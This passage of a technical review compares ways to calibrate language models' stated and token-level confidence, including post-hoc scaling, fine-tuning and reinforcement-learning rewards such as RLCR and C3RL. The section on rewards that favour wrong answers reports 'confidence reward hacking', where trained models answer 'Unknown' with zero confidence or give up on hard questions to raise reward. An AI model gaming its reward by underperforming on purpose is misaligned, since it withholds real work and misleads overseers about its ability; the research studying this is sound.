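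Nikas and colleagues therefore applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression to the original, steered and fine-tuned models. For MMLU, they fitted all four methods on the validation questions and evaluated them on the test questions. The LoRA and DART models had also trained on 5,000 other labelled questions, but a method with one to three parameters would have gained little from that extra data. Post-hoc calibration had an advantage on TruthfulQA, because the corrections were fitted on TruthfulQA questions while the fine-tuned models had trained only on MMLU data.

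For logit-based confidence, all four corrections greatly reduced the calibration error of the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. LoRA and DART often still had a better AUC-EURO after the same correction, and the researchers report the same pattern for the other six models. Steering kept its gain in AUC-EURO after calibration only on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so on the other models a fitted function could apparently do everything steering did.

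The remaining gains suggest that fine-tuning improved discrimination, at least on the multiple-choice questions, where accuracy changed little. On AmbigQA, better answers could explain part of the gain, because a score relative to an oracle can rise with accuracy even if discrimination doesn't improve. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining scores 0, a calibrated model with no discrimination should always abstain at 43% accuracy, which earns it nothing. At 60% accuracy it should always answer, and it earns 0.2 points per question, a third of the 0.6 that an oracle would earn.

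The evidence for verbalised confidence is much weaker. Before fine-tuning, verbalised confidence was far less well calibrated than logit-based confidence, and fine-tuning generally improved it less. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, steering had little effect on MMLU or TruthfulQA. DART improved AUC-EURO only on MMLU, so a post-hoc correction had no gain to preserve on TruthfulQA. Nikas and colleagues also applied the four corrections to verbalised confidence, but they claim that the gains persist across models only for logit-based confidence. Formatting also affected some of the verbalised results. A response without a readable answer and confidence counted as a wrong answer at 100% confidence, which particularly affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA and DART training on AmbigQA.

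The combined gains were also not consistently additive. That is what one would expect if fine-tuning and post-hoc calibration partly remove the same overconfidence.

For a user who has task labels and only wants a lower ECE, these results give little reason to fine-tune. Jin and colleagues' temperatures removed between 47% and 87% of the error on their four models, and CALM didn't match them on any. Fine-tuning is worth considering when the user needs more accurate answers or a better ranking of which answers to check. Even then, the fine-tuned model needs its own post-hoc correction, fitted on questions it wasn't trained on, because its confidence on the training questions will be too high for its accuracy on new ones.

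## Reinforcement learning for calibrated confidence compared with post-hoc scaling

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which needs a target for every training example, reinforcement learning needs only a score for whatever the model writes. It can therefore train a model to reason at length, answer, and then state its confidence in words, though how well calibrated that confidence is depends on the reward.

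### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$ whatever confidence the model states, so a model that always writes "100%" is not penalized. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so a model that maximizes reward should always guess.

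Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence $q$ from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Take an answer that has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
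|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

Overstating the confidence costs 0.1225, which is the square of the 35-point exaggeration. In general,

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The penalty $(q-p)^2$ is zero when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals the true probability $p$ that its answer is correct, and the remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true probability. This result is Damani and colleagues' main theorem.

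### Rewards that favour wrong answers

If the reward contained only the squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn −0.24 on average when given with 60% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0, a higher reward. Log loss has the same problem, with an expected reward of −0.673 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

Adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer doesn't always make an honest attempt better than a deliberately wrong answer. With log loss, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has a higher reward, 0.

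Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general test (this is not the Tan of BaseCal). Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If honesty is the best policy, an honest model's expected reward and its slope are

$$W(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p), \qquad W'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

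The slope has this simple form because, at the optimum, a small change in the stated confidence makes no difference to the expected reward. Improving the answer therefore raises the expected reward only if a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, it is enough to check that $f(0)$ is at least $g(0)$. RLCR just passes because both are 0. If the squared error counts double, the reward fails because $f(0)$ is −1 and $g(0)$ is 0. On a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt would then have an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberate error with zero confidence would get 0.

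Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards on maths problems and on questions from HotpotQA, some with relevant source texts removed. The table gives the accuracy afterwards on some of the test sets.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
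| Log loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and double squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

These failures have been called confidence reward hacking. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With double squared error, it lost about half its correct answers on the hard HotpotQA questions but only a sixth on the easy ones, as one would expect if it gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. An average over all questions could hide this difference.

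The theory doesn't predict every result. BigMath's hard problems were hard enough that giving up would earn more reward than trying under both mixed rewards that fail the test, yet accuracy fell by less than five points, so training evidently doesn't always lead the model to exploit this incentive. A hybrid of squared error and log loss passes the test but still cut accuracy on DeepMath's hard problems from 41.9% to 29.2%, so something other than the incentive to give up can also damage the answers. Log loss doesn't create that incentive if its weight is small enough and the confidence can't go too close to 0 or 1.

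Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. They trained two other models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and stated confidence generally shifted in the expected direction on all three. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format. A post-hoc function with an intercept could remove the same kind of average bias, but the main comparisons are only between rewards. They focus on accuracy and average bias instead of ECE and AUROC, and use questions from the training datasets. They therefore can't show whether any of the rewards works better than ordinary training followed by scaling, or how the confidence transfers to new tasks.

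### RLCR against the answer's token probability

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question needs two paragraphs of source text to answer, and they removed one, both or neither. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, each containing its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes responses that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

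The baseline for RLCR was a model trained by ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correctness. Five sources of confidence were tested for the RLVR model. The table shows three of them: its stated confidence, the average probability of its answer tokens, and a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained with log loss on its graded answers. The other two were a similar classifier trained with squared error and a linear probe that read the model's final-layer hidden state. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, maths, science and common sense.

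| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.36 for the unscaled token probability, which had the higher AUROC. Platt scaling would have kept that AUROC and, with 20,000 labelled training questions available, would very likely have removed most of the ECE. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer RLCR to logit-only calibration on HotpotQA itself. RLCR's Brier score there was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for a constant confidence equal to its accuracy.

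The results on other tasks are more favourable to RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.68, against 0.60 for the token probability, and a strictly increasing correction to the token probability can't close such a gap on any one dataset. RLCR's calibration was still poor, with an ECE of 0.21. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, its confidences often added up to more than 1.

On maths, RLCR had a clear advantage even on familiar questions. After training on 15,000 problems, the token probability had an AUROC of only 0.52, so rescaling it would have given nearly the same confidence for every answer. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.10, with accuracy of 72.7% against 72.9%. The separate classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and the same ECE. On five non-maths or unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's AUROC fell to 0.60 and its ECE rose to 0.25, while accuracy was 50.9%.

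A short round of supervised training before RLCR, on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, raised the maths AUROC to 0.78. But accuracy on the other datasets dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

RLCR's reward seems to improve calibration more than the request for an analysis does. When the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

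### Rewarding Doubt and fixed answers

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses log loss as the whole reward but trains only the confidence with it. The model first writes an answer, which training then treats as part of the question, so deliberate errors can't improve the reward. The model then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward calculation divides this number by 10 and keeps the result slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the log loss stays finite. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after this training.

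| Confidence on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Sequence probability | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated, after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The sequence probability comes from the original model's logits, again without any correction, so it is unfair to compare its ECE of 0.316 with that of a method trained on labelled answers. The trained method's AUROC of 0.859, against 0.780 for the sequence probability, is good evidence that training added information to the stated confidence, though the two methods used different prompts and so scored somewhat different answers.

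Four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.907. Their calibration varied much more, and Qwen2.5-3B still had an ECE of 0.148 after training. As with ConfTuner, a post-hoc function fitted to the stated confidences could have corrected much of the remaining miscalibration. The classifier on hidden states had a lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt on all five models, but a lower AUROC on four of them.

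Bani-Harouni and colleagues then tested the TriviaQA-trained Llama model on multiple-choice questions, comparing its confidence with the original model's stated confidence. On medical questions from MedQA, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE was 0.293, no better than before. Accuracy was about 52% on MedQA and 72% on CommonsenseQA. They didn't include the probability of the chosen option in the comparison, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning transferred better than the logits would have.

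On QAMPARI, where each question has several correct answers, a separately trained model had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.695. Sequence probability had an ECE of 0.532 and an AUROC of 0.594. About a quarter of the answers given were correct, so a constant confidence of 25% would have had a lower ECE than either method.

### C3RL's threshold reward

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, replace the squared error with a simpler rule. In C3RL, the model states a confidence from 1 to 10, and the reward has three parts:

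1. 1 for a correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
2. $+\beta$ for a right answer with a confidence above 5 or a wrong answer with 5 or less, and $-\beta$ in the other two cases.
3. $+\alpha$ for a right answer to a question that the untrained model got wrong in all ten attempts, and $-\alpha$ for a wrong answer to one it always got right.

When the model gives a low-confidence answer to a question that the untrained model sometimes got right, the reward is $1-\beta$ if the answer is correct and $\beta$ if it is wrong. Deliberate errors therefore do not increase the reward as long as $\beta$ is at most one half.

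The second part is not a strictly proper scoring rule, because 6 and 10 earn the same reward. It trains the model only to judge whether an answer's chance of being correct is above or below 50%. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that C3RL produced more varied confidences than RLCR, which mostly stated 1 or 10. The rewards' optima don't explain this, since RLCR's reward is the one that favours a 6 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct. The difference must come from how the training proceeded.

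The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both trained on about 106,000 problems in maths, science and logic. The table averages results on held-out problems of the same kind and on two exam collections, AGIEval and MMLU. SaySelf, an earlier method, bases its reward only on the squared error.

| Training | Qwen accuracy | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Llama accuracy | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC |
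|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 0.337 | 0.554 | 43.9% | 0.276 | 0.569 |
| RLVR | 65.3% | 0.300 | 0.550 | 48.9% | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| SaySelf | 56.6% | 0.117 | 0.761 | 23.3% | 0.081 | 0.667 |
| RLCR | 64.4% | 0.163 | 0.674 | 46.7% | 0.112 | 0.709 |
| C3RL | 64.5% | 0.107 | 0.696 | 50.1% | 0.159 | 0.691 |

SaySelf gave Llama the lowest ECE in the table but nearly halved its accuracy. A model can have a low ECE despite many wrong answers if it assigns them low confidence. C3RL kept the accuracy of both models, but its calibration was better than RLCR's only on Qwen. On Llama, RLCR had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC. On three benchmarks with images, C3RL gave Qwen 53.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.109 and an AUROC of 0.644, compared with 51.3%, 0.182 and 0.650 for RLCR.

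These ECEs are very noisy because the published formula puts only 20 answers in each bin. With bins that small, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.08. The comparison can rank the rewards, but it can't show that any of them improves on RLVR with scaled logits, because it includes neither token probabilities nor a post-hoc correction. Asking the untrained Qwen model each question ten times and measuring the agreement among its answers gave an AUROC of 0.744, higher than C3RL's, and an accuracy of 59.2%.

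### Training the probability of the decision token

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison with logit-only calibration in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They define confidence as the probability of the single token that expresses the model's decision, such as an option letter or the word "Safe". They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 messages from OpenAI's content-moderation dataset. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to decide without reasoning, and GRPO to train them to reason first.

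Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. After reasoning, the models gave the decision token a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses. Rewarding the better responses can't improve calibration if all the responses have the same confidence level.

To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new token again had a probability close to 1. The decision token apparently copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability reflects little of the doubt about whether that conclusion is right. This may also be why the answer tokens contained so little information in RLCR's maths experiments.

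The calibration-aware method applies GRPO to the reasoning but trains the decision token separately. The target for that token is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE, both in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter model. The training data does not include OpenBookQA or XSTest.

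| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 | 82.4 / 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 | 95.6 / 1.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 88.5 / 7.1 |
| XSTest | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest ECE on both training tasks for all three model sizes. GRPO was about three points more accurate on average, but its ECE was close to its error rate, as expected from a model that is nearly always certain. The calibration-aware method fell between the two on the training tasks and did very well on OpenBookQA. The results for all the trained models may be slightly inflated because the researchers used the test set to choose the best checkpoint.

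The calibration-aware target has a flaw that a little algebra reveals. If a decision has a probability $p$ of being right among $K$ options, the token probability that minimises the expected loss is

$$q^* = p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

With two options, the loss favors a probability of 0.8 for a decision that is right 60% of the time, so it encourages overconfidence. At 88.5% accuracy on the two-option moderation task, this would put average confidence nearly six points above accuracy, which could account for most of the 7.1% ECE. A post-hoc function can correct this exactly by converting the probability $q$ to $(Kq-1)/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of options.

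Yaldiz and colleagues tested two post-hoc corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, but not temperature scaling. They fitted both on part of the OpenAI moderation data and applied them to the rest of that data and to XSTest. All figures are ECEs in per cent.

| Model and test set | GRPO | GRPO, Platt | GRPO, isotonic | Calibration-aware | Calibration-aware, Platt | Calibration-aware, isotonic |
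|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, OpenAI | 12.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 4B, OpenAI | 11.0 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 8B, OpenAI | 10.7 | 10.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 1.7B, XSTest | 20.2 | 10.9 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| 4B, XSTest | 12.2 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 8B, XSTest | 13.5 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

On the OpenAI data, isotonic regression after ordinary GRPO beat calibration-aware training alone for every model. This contradicts the paper's claim that its training gives larger and more consistent improvements. With isotonic regression applied to both models, the calibration-aware one had the lower ECE in five of six cases, so the two approaches work well together.

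Platt scaling did not change the 8-billion-parameter GRPO model's ECE on the OpenAI data. This suggests that the fit failed, because the intercept alone should have brought average confidence close to accuracy.

The table doesn't include AUROC or Brier scores, so it can't show how useful the corrected confidences are. After isotonic regression, the GRPO model might give nearly every decision a confidence of about 89%. The original probabilities may still contain some ranking information, since 0.999 and 0.99999 differ by almost five units of log-odds. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, a similarly inflated token probability had an AUROC of 0.72. Temperature scaling could use such differences if they exist and the API doesn't round them away.

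### Confidence in words and who can train it

A model trained with RLCR or Rewarding Doubt writes its confidence as part of its reply, so any person or program that can read the text can use it. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) apply the log-loss reward to an agent that proposes a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 10. A second agent reads the diagnosis and the confidence and decides whether to order another medical test.

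The stated number can also reflect doubts from the reasoning that are no longer reflected in the final answer's logits. The best evidence of this is RLCR's AUROC of 0.67 on maths, against 0.52 for the token probability. A user with access to the full log-probabilities could look for the missing information elsewhere in the response, but none of these experiments tested a correction that uses it.

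However, only someone who can train the model can use these methods. A customer of a closed model depends on its owner to choose a reward that favors calibration, whereas anyone who receives log-probabilities can fit a temperature. The training also needs questions whose answers a program can check. The experiments above used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the gains in discrimination persist in much larger models, which may already state their confidence more accurately.

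## Tests under changed data, mixed tasks and long answers

A fitted correction gives a score a confidence of 80% if 80% of the calibration answers with that score were right. It stays calibrated on new data as long as this proportion stays the same at every score, even if the mix of scores changes. For example, if the new questions have smaller margins and the model gets more of them wrong, average confidence falls along with accuracy. The correction fails when the proportion of right answers at a given score changes. In the earlier example, every question had a margin of 3, and a temperature of 2.16 gave a confidence of 80%. If the model gets only 65% of a new set right with the same margin, confidence stays at 80%, so the ECE is 0.15, and the change can't be detected from the logits.

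In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues fitted temperatures for image classifiers on clean images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. Temperature scaling did well on clean images but fell behind other methods as the corruption grew. Every method got worse, but ensembles of several networks held up best.

### Moving a correction to another task

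Several of the language-model studies described earlier also tested a correction on data that differed from the data used to fit it. The first row gives an average over Jin and colleagues' four models, and each of the other rows covers one model.

| Method | Matched data | ECE | Changed data | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fitted and tested on MCQA | 0.04 | Fitted on Alpaca, tested on MCQA | 0.17 |
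| ConfTuner | Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 0.04 | Trained on school mathematics, tested on HotpotQA | 0.23 |
| Classifier on an RLVR model's answers | Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 0.07 | Tested on six other datasets | 0.24 |
| RLCR | Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 0.03 | Tested on six other datasets | 0.21 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Trained and tested on TriviaQA | 0.02 | Tested on CommonsenseQA | 0.29 |

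The changes in data differ too much in difficulty to rank the methods, but fine-tuning clearly doesn't protect calibration against a change of task. Temperatures fitted on Alpaca left the average ECE at 0.17, the same as with no correction, though Alpaca was an odd choice for fitting a multiple-choice temperature.

A user with a few hundred labels from the new task can refit a Platt curve and remove most of the ECE in the table, but refitting won't restore lost discrimination, which AUROC measures. When Damani and colleagues moved from HotpotQA to the other datasets, the token probability lost about half of its advantage over a random ranking, while RLCR's stated confidence lost almost none.

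### Refitting after the model changes

A change in the model can make a temperature correction inaccurate even if the questions stay the same. Suppose an update doubles the margin in the example from 3 to 6 but leaves accuracy at 80%. The old temperature of 2.16, which turned the margin of 3 into odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence, turns the new margin into odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. Matching the 80% accuracy now requires a temperature of 4.33. Further post-training can have this kind of effect, as DPO did on Luo and colleagues' Llama model.

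Changing how a model produces its answers can have the same effect without changing its weights. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer MMLU questions, then criticise and revise their own answers over several rounds. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. ECE rose steadily with each round. One likely reason is that a model tends to assign higher probability to text it has already written, so its confidence in an answer can rise each time the answer reappears in the prompt, whether or not it is right.

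The ECEs were so high that the result may not hold for better models. Llama-2's stayed below 0.7, and the other model's were higher. An overconfident model can reach an ECE of 0.7 only if it gets at most 30% of the questions right, and random guessing gets about 25% on MMLU.

Huang and colleagues also compared calibrating once before the revisions, once after them, and after every round. They used an adapted form of Thermometer, which isn't a logit-only method. The paper's abstract says that calibrating after every round worked best, but its introduction says that calibrating once at the end gave the lowest ECE. Either way, as one would expect, the best schedule fits the correction to the revised answers.

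The direction of the change is hard to predict. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction lowered Llama-2's ECE compared with plain prompting, but gave the DeepSeek-trained model one of its highest ECEs. A user therefore can't adjust an old temperature by rule of thumb after an update, and has to collect newly graded answers.

### Global and local Platt scaling for code revision

One temperature or Platt curve may also have to cover several kinds of question. As the two-topic example showed, it can then be right on average but 15 points off on each topic. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate curves for different groups of examples work better than one. The study used 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and three tasks: repairing 777 bugs, repairing 1,041 security vulnerabilities,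 and revising 900 pieces of code in response to a reviewer's comment.

These tests used more than one definition of "correct". Exact match requires the revised code to be the same as the reference, apart from whitespace. Edit progress counts a revision as correct if it brings the code closer to the reference. For vulnerabilities, a revision could also pass if a code-checking tool no longer flagged it. Llama-3.1-70B's success rate on vulnerabilities was 10%, 31% or 73%, depending on the definition. A confidence score fitted to one definition is therefore badly wrong for another, even on the same revisions.

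The baseline, global Platt scaling, fits one slope and one intercept per task. The local version works as follows:

1. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, processes each input together with the model's revision. A second step compresses the result to 20 numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the labelled examples by these numbers and the uncorrected confidence.
3. Each group gets its own Platt curve.
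4. A new revision gets the curve of the group that contains its nearest neighbour. If that neighbour belongs to no group, the revision gets either the global curve or no correction.

The groups are based on similar text and similar confidence rather than fixed categories such as programming language. Unlike logit-only calibration, the method also uses the text, but it doesn't need the code-writing model's hidden states.

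Lin and colleagues varied the minimum number of labelled examples per group between 50 and 150. The standard error of a group's accuracy can be as high as 7 percentage points with 50 labels and 4 with 150. The full calibration sets, which contained 1,615 examples for vulnerabilities and 1,917 for each of the other tasks, usually yielded about four to seven groups.

The table averages the 14 models' results, using the probability of the least likely token in the revision as the score.

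| Task and definition of correct | ECE, global | ECE, local | Brier, global | Brier, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, exact match | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.166 | 0.161 |
| Vulnerabilities, edit progress | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Review comments, exact match | 0.154 | 0.115 | 0.195 | 0.193 |
| Review comments, edit progress | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.230 | 0.211 |

For bugs and vulnerabilities, global Platt scaling already worked well and grouping added little. Grouping helped more on review comments, where the global curve failed. Lin and colleagues attribute that failure partly to the variety of the comments. They also point out that the test data differed from the calibration data. The calibration examples came from a large collection cleaned by a language model, while the test examples were hand-picked and then reworded so that the models would not recognise them.

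Their own results suggest that the change of data was the main problem. With sequence likelihood as the score, global Platt scaling gave CodeLlama-70B nearly the same confidence on every review comment, with an ECE of 0.31 for edit progress. The model succeeded on 72% of the comments, so its confidence must have been about 41%, since 31 points above 72% would exceed 100%. The curve apparently reflected a much lower success rate in the calibration set, possibly because some of that set's reference solutions were poor.

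A comparison with temperature scaling, which has no intercept to store an average success rate, supports the same conclusion. For CodeLlama-70B and exact matches, the intercept in global Platt scaling helped on bugs, where the success rate stayed the same (an ECE of 0.04, against 0.18 for temperature scaling). It did harm on review comments, where the rate changed (0.21 against 0.09).

This may also explain some of the benefit of grouping. On review comments, the best setting for most models left revisions outside the groups uncorrected, so the outdated intercept wasn't applied to them. But mixing several curves with uncorrected scores probably made the ranking worse. For exact matches, ECE fell from 0.154 to 0.115, which should have lowered the Brier score by roughly 0.01 if discrimination had stayed the same, but the score fell by only 0.002.

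The local results are somewhat optimistic because Lin and colleagues chose the clustering settings that did best on the test data. In a separate experiment with two models, they needed 20% to 40% of the review test set, or 180 to 360 labelled examples from the new data, to find nearly optimal settings. Refitting the global curve on 180 such examples would usually bring its average confidence within about four percentage points of the true success rate. Their main comparison doesn't include this simpler alternative.

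### Wording and meaning

The choice of score made at least as much difference as the grouping. Code revisions consist mostly of copied or predictable tokens, with a few uncertain ones that determine what changes. Suppose all 100 tokens in a revision have a probability of 0.99. Lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the geometric mean only from 0.990 to 0.978, but it reduces the minimum from 0.99 to 0.3.

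On bugs, the probability of the least likely token was better than sequence likelihood at ranking correct revisions above incorrect ones. Its rank correlation with exact matches was between 0.26 and 0.45 across the models, compared with 0.13 to 0.39 for the two whole-sequence scores. On review comments, the whole-sequence scores did better, at 0.32 to 0.49, compared with 0.25 to 0.48 for the three scores based on uncertain tokens. Lin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A warning from a code checker usually has one obvious fix, so an unlikely token suggests a mistake. A reviewer's comment often allows several good revisions, so a token can be unlikely just because the model had other good options.

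Yet the whole-sequence scores often failed completely after Platt scaling, even on review comments, where they ranked revisions well. The problem here was the fitted function, which gave almost every revision the same confidence. Its input was the average token probability, which is close to 1 for nearly every revision. The slope would have to be about 63 for confidence to rise from 40% to 70% between averages of 0.97 and 0.99. The fitting routine penalised large slopes, and at a common default strength the penalty for a slope of 63 would be larger than the entire log loss on the calibration set. Using the log-odds of the score, or rescaling the score before the fit, should avoid this.

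Free text has the more basic problem that one meaning can have many wordings. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.15. Each wording looks doubtful, but the model gives the meaning a probability of 0.95. In general, the probability of a meaning $m$ is the sum over all the texts $y$ that express it:

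$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y \in m} p(y \mid x)$$

The log-probabilities of one answer give only one term of this sum. A temperature fitted to that term can't be used to estimate the others, because they depend on how many other wordings have the same meaning. Sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how often they agree gives an estimate of the whole sum.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are often well calibrated when their confidence is measured this way, even though they are trained only to predict the next token. They argue that if a model gave one meaning too much probability, shifting some of it to other meanings would lower the training loss. Training should therefore correct the excess, as long as the model can estimate how likely each meaning is before it starts writing.

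The theory predicts two exceptions, and the experiments confirmed both. Reinforcement learning breaks this calibration because it replaces the training loss with a reward. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out its steps before answering, breaks it because the model can't predict its answer until it has done the reasoning. Mattei and Loureiro also cite these two effects as the main threats to the calibration models acquire in pre-training.

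### Four kinds of confidence on long scientific answers

The largest test of confidence on long answers seems to contradict the result on reasoning. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from 12 open instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Responses averaged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA.

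The study is smaller than its number of responses suggests, because each dataset contributed only 250 questions. The models gave ten responses to every prompt, and for multiple choice they judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. The researchers compared verbalised confidence, P(True), agreement among the ten responses ("answer consistency") and claim-conditioned probability, which compares each token with likely alternatives that contradict it and then multiplies the results.

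| Confidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Verbalised | A few high numbers dominate; little relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models |
| P(True) | Many models stay close to 1 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Close to 0 for long answers |
| Answer consistency | Rises with accuracy across models and datasets |

Claim-conditioned probability fails mostly because it multiplies the confidences of many tokens. If each of 2,403 tokens has a confidence of 0.999, the product is 0.09; at 0.99 each, it is about 3 in 100 billion. A fitted function could undo some of this, for example by dividing the logarithm of the product by the length. But Müller and colleagues tested all four scores without post-hoc correction. They also left out scores that don't run from 0 to 1, such as perplexity, although Platt scaling can turn these into probabilities. Their results show which scores are calibrated to begin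 with, but are weaker evidence of which would be best after a fit.

Müller and colleagues conclude that calibration over meanings persists in long chains of reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding. Part of Müller and colleagues' evidence is also weaker than it looks, because they summarise each calibration curve by the correlation between confidence and accuracy over the bins. A curve can have a perfect correlation and still be far from the diagonal, for example if accuracy rises only from 50% to 60% as confidence rises from 0% to 100%.

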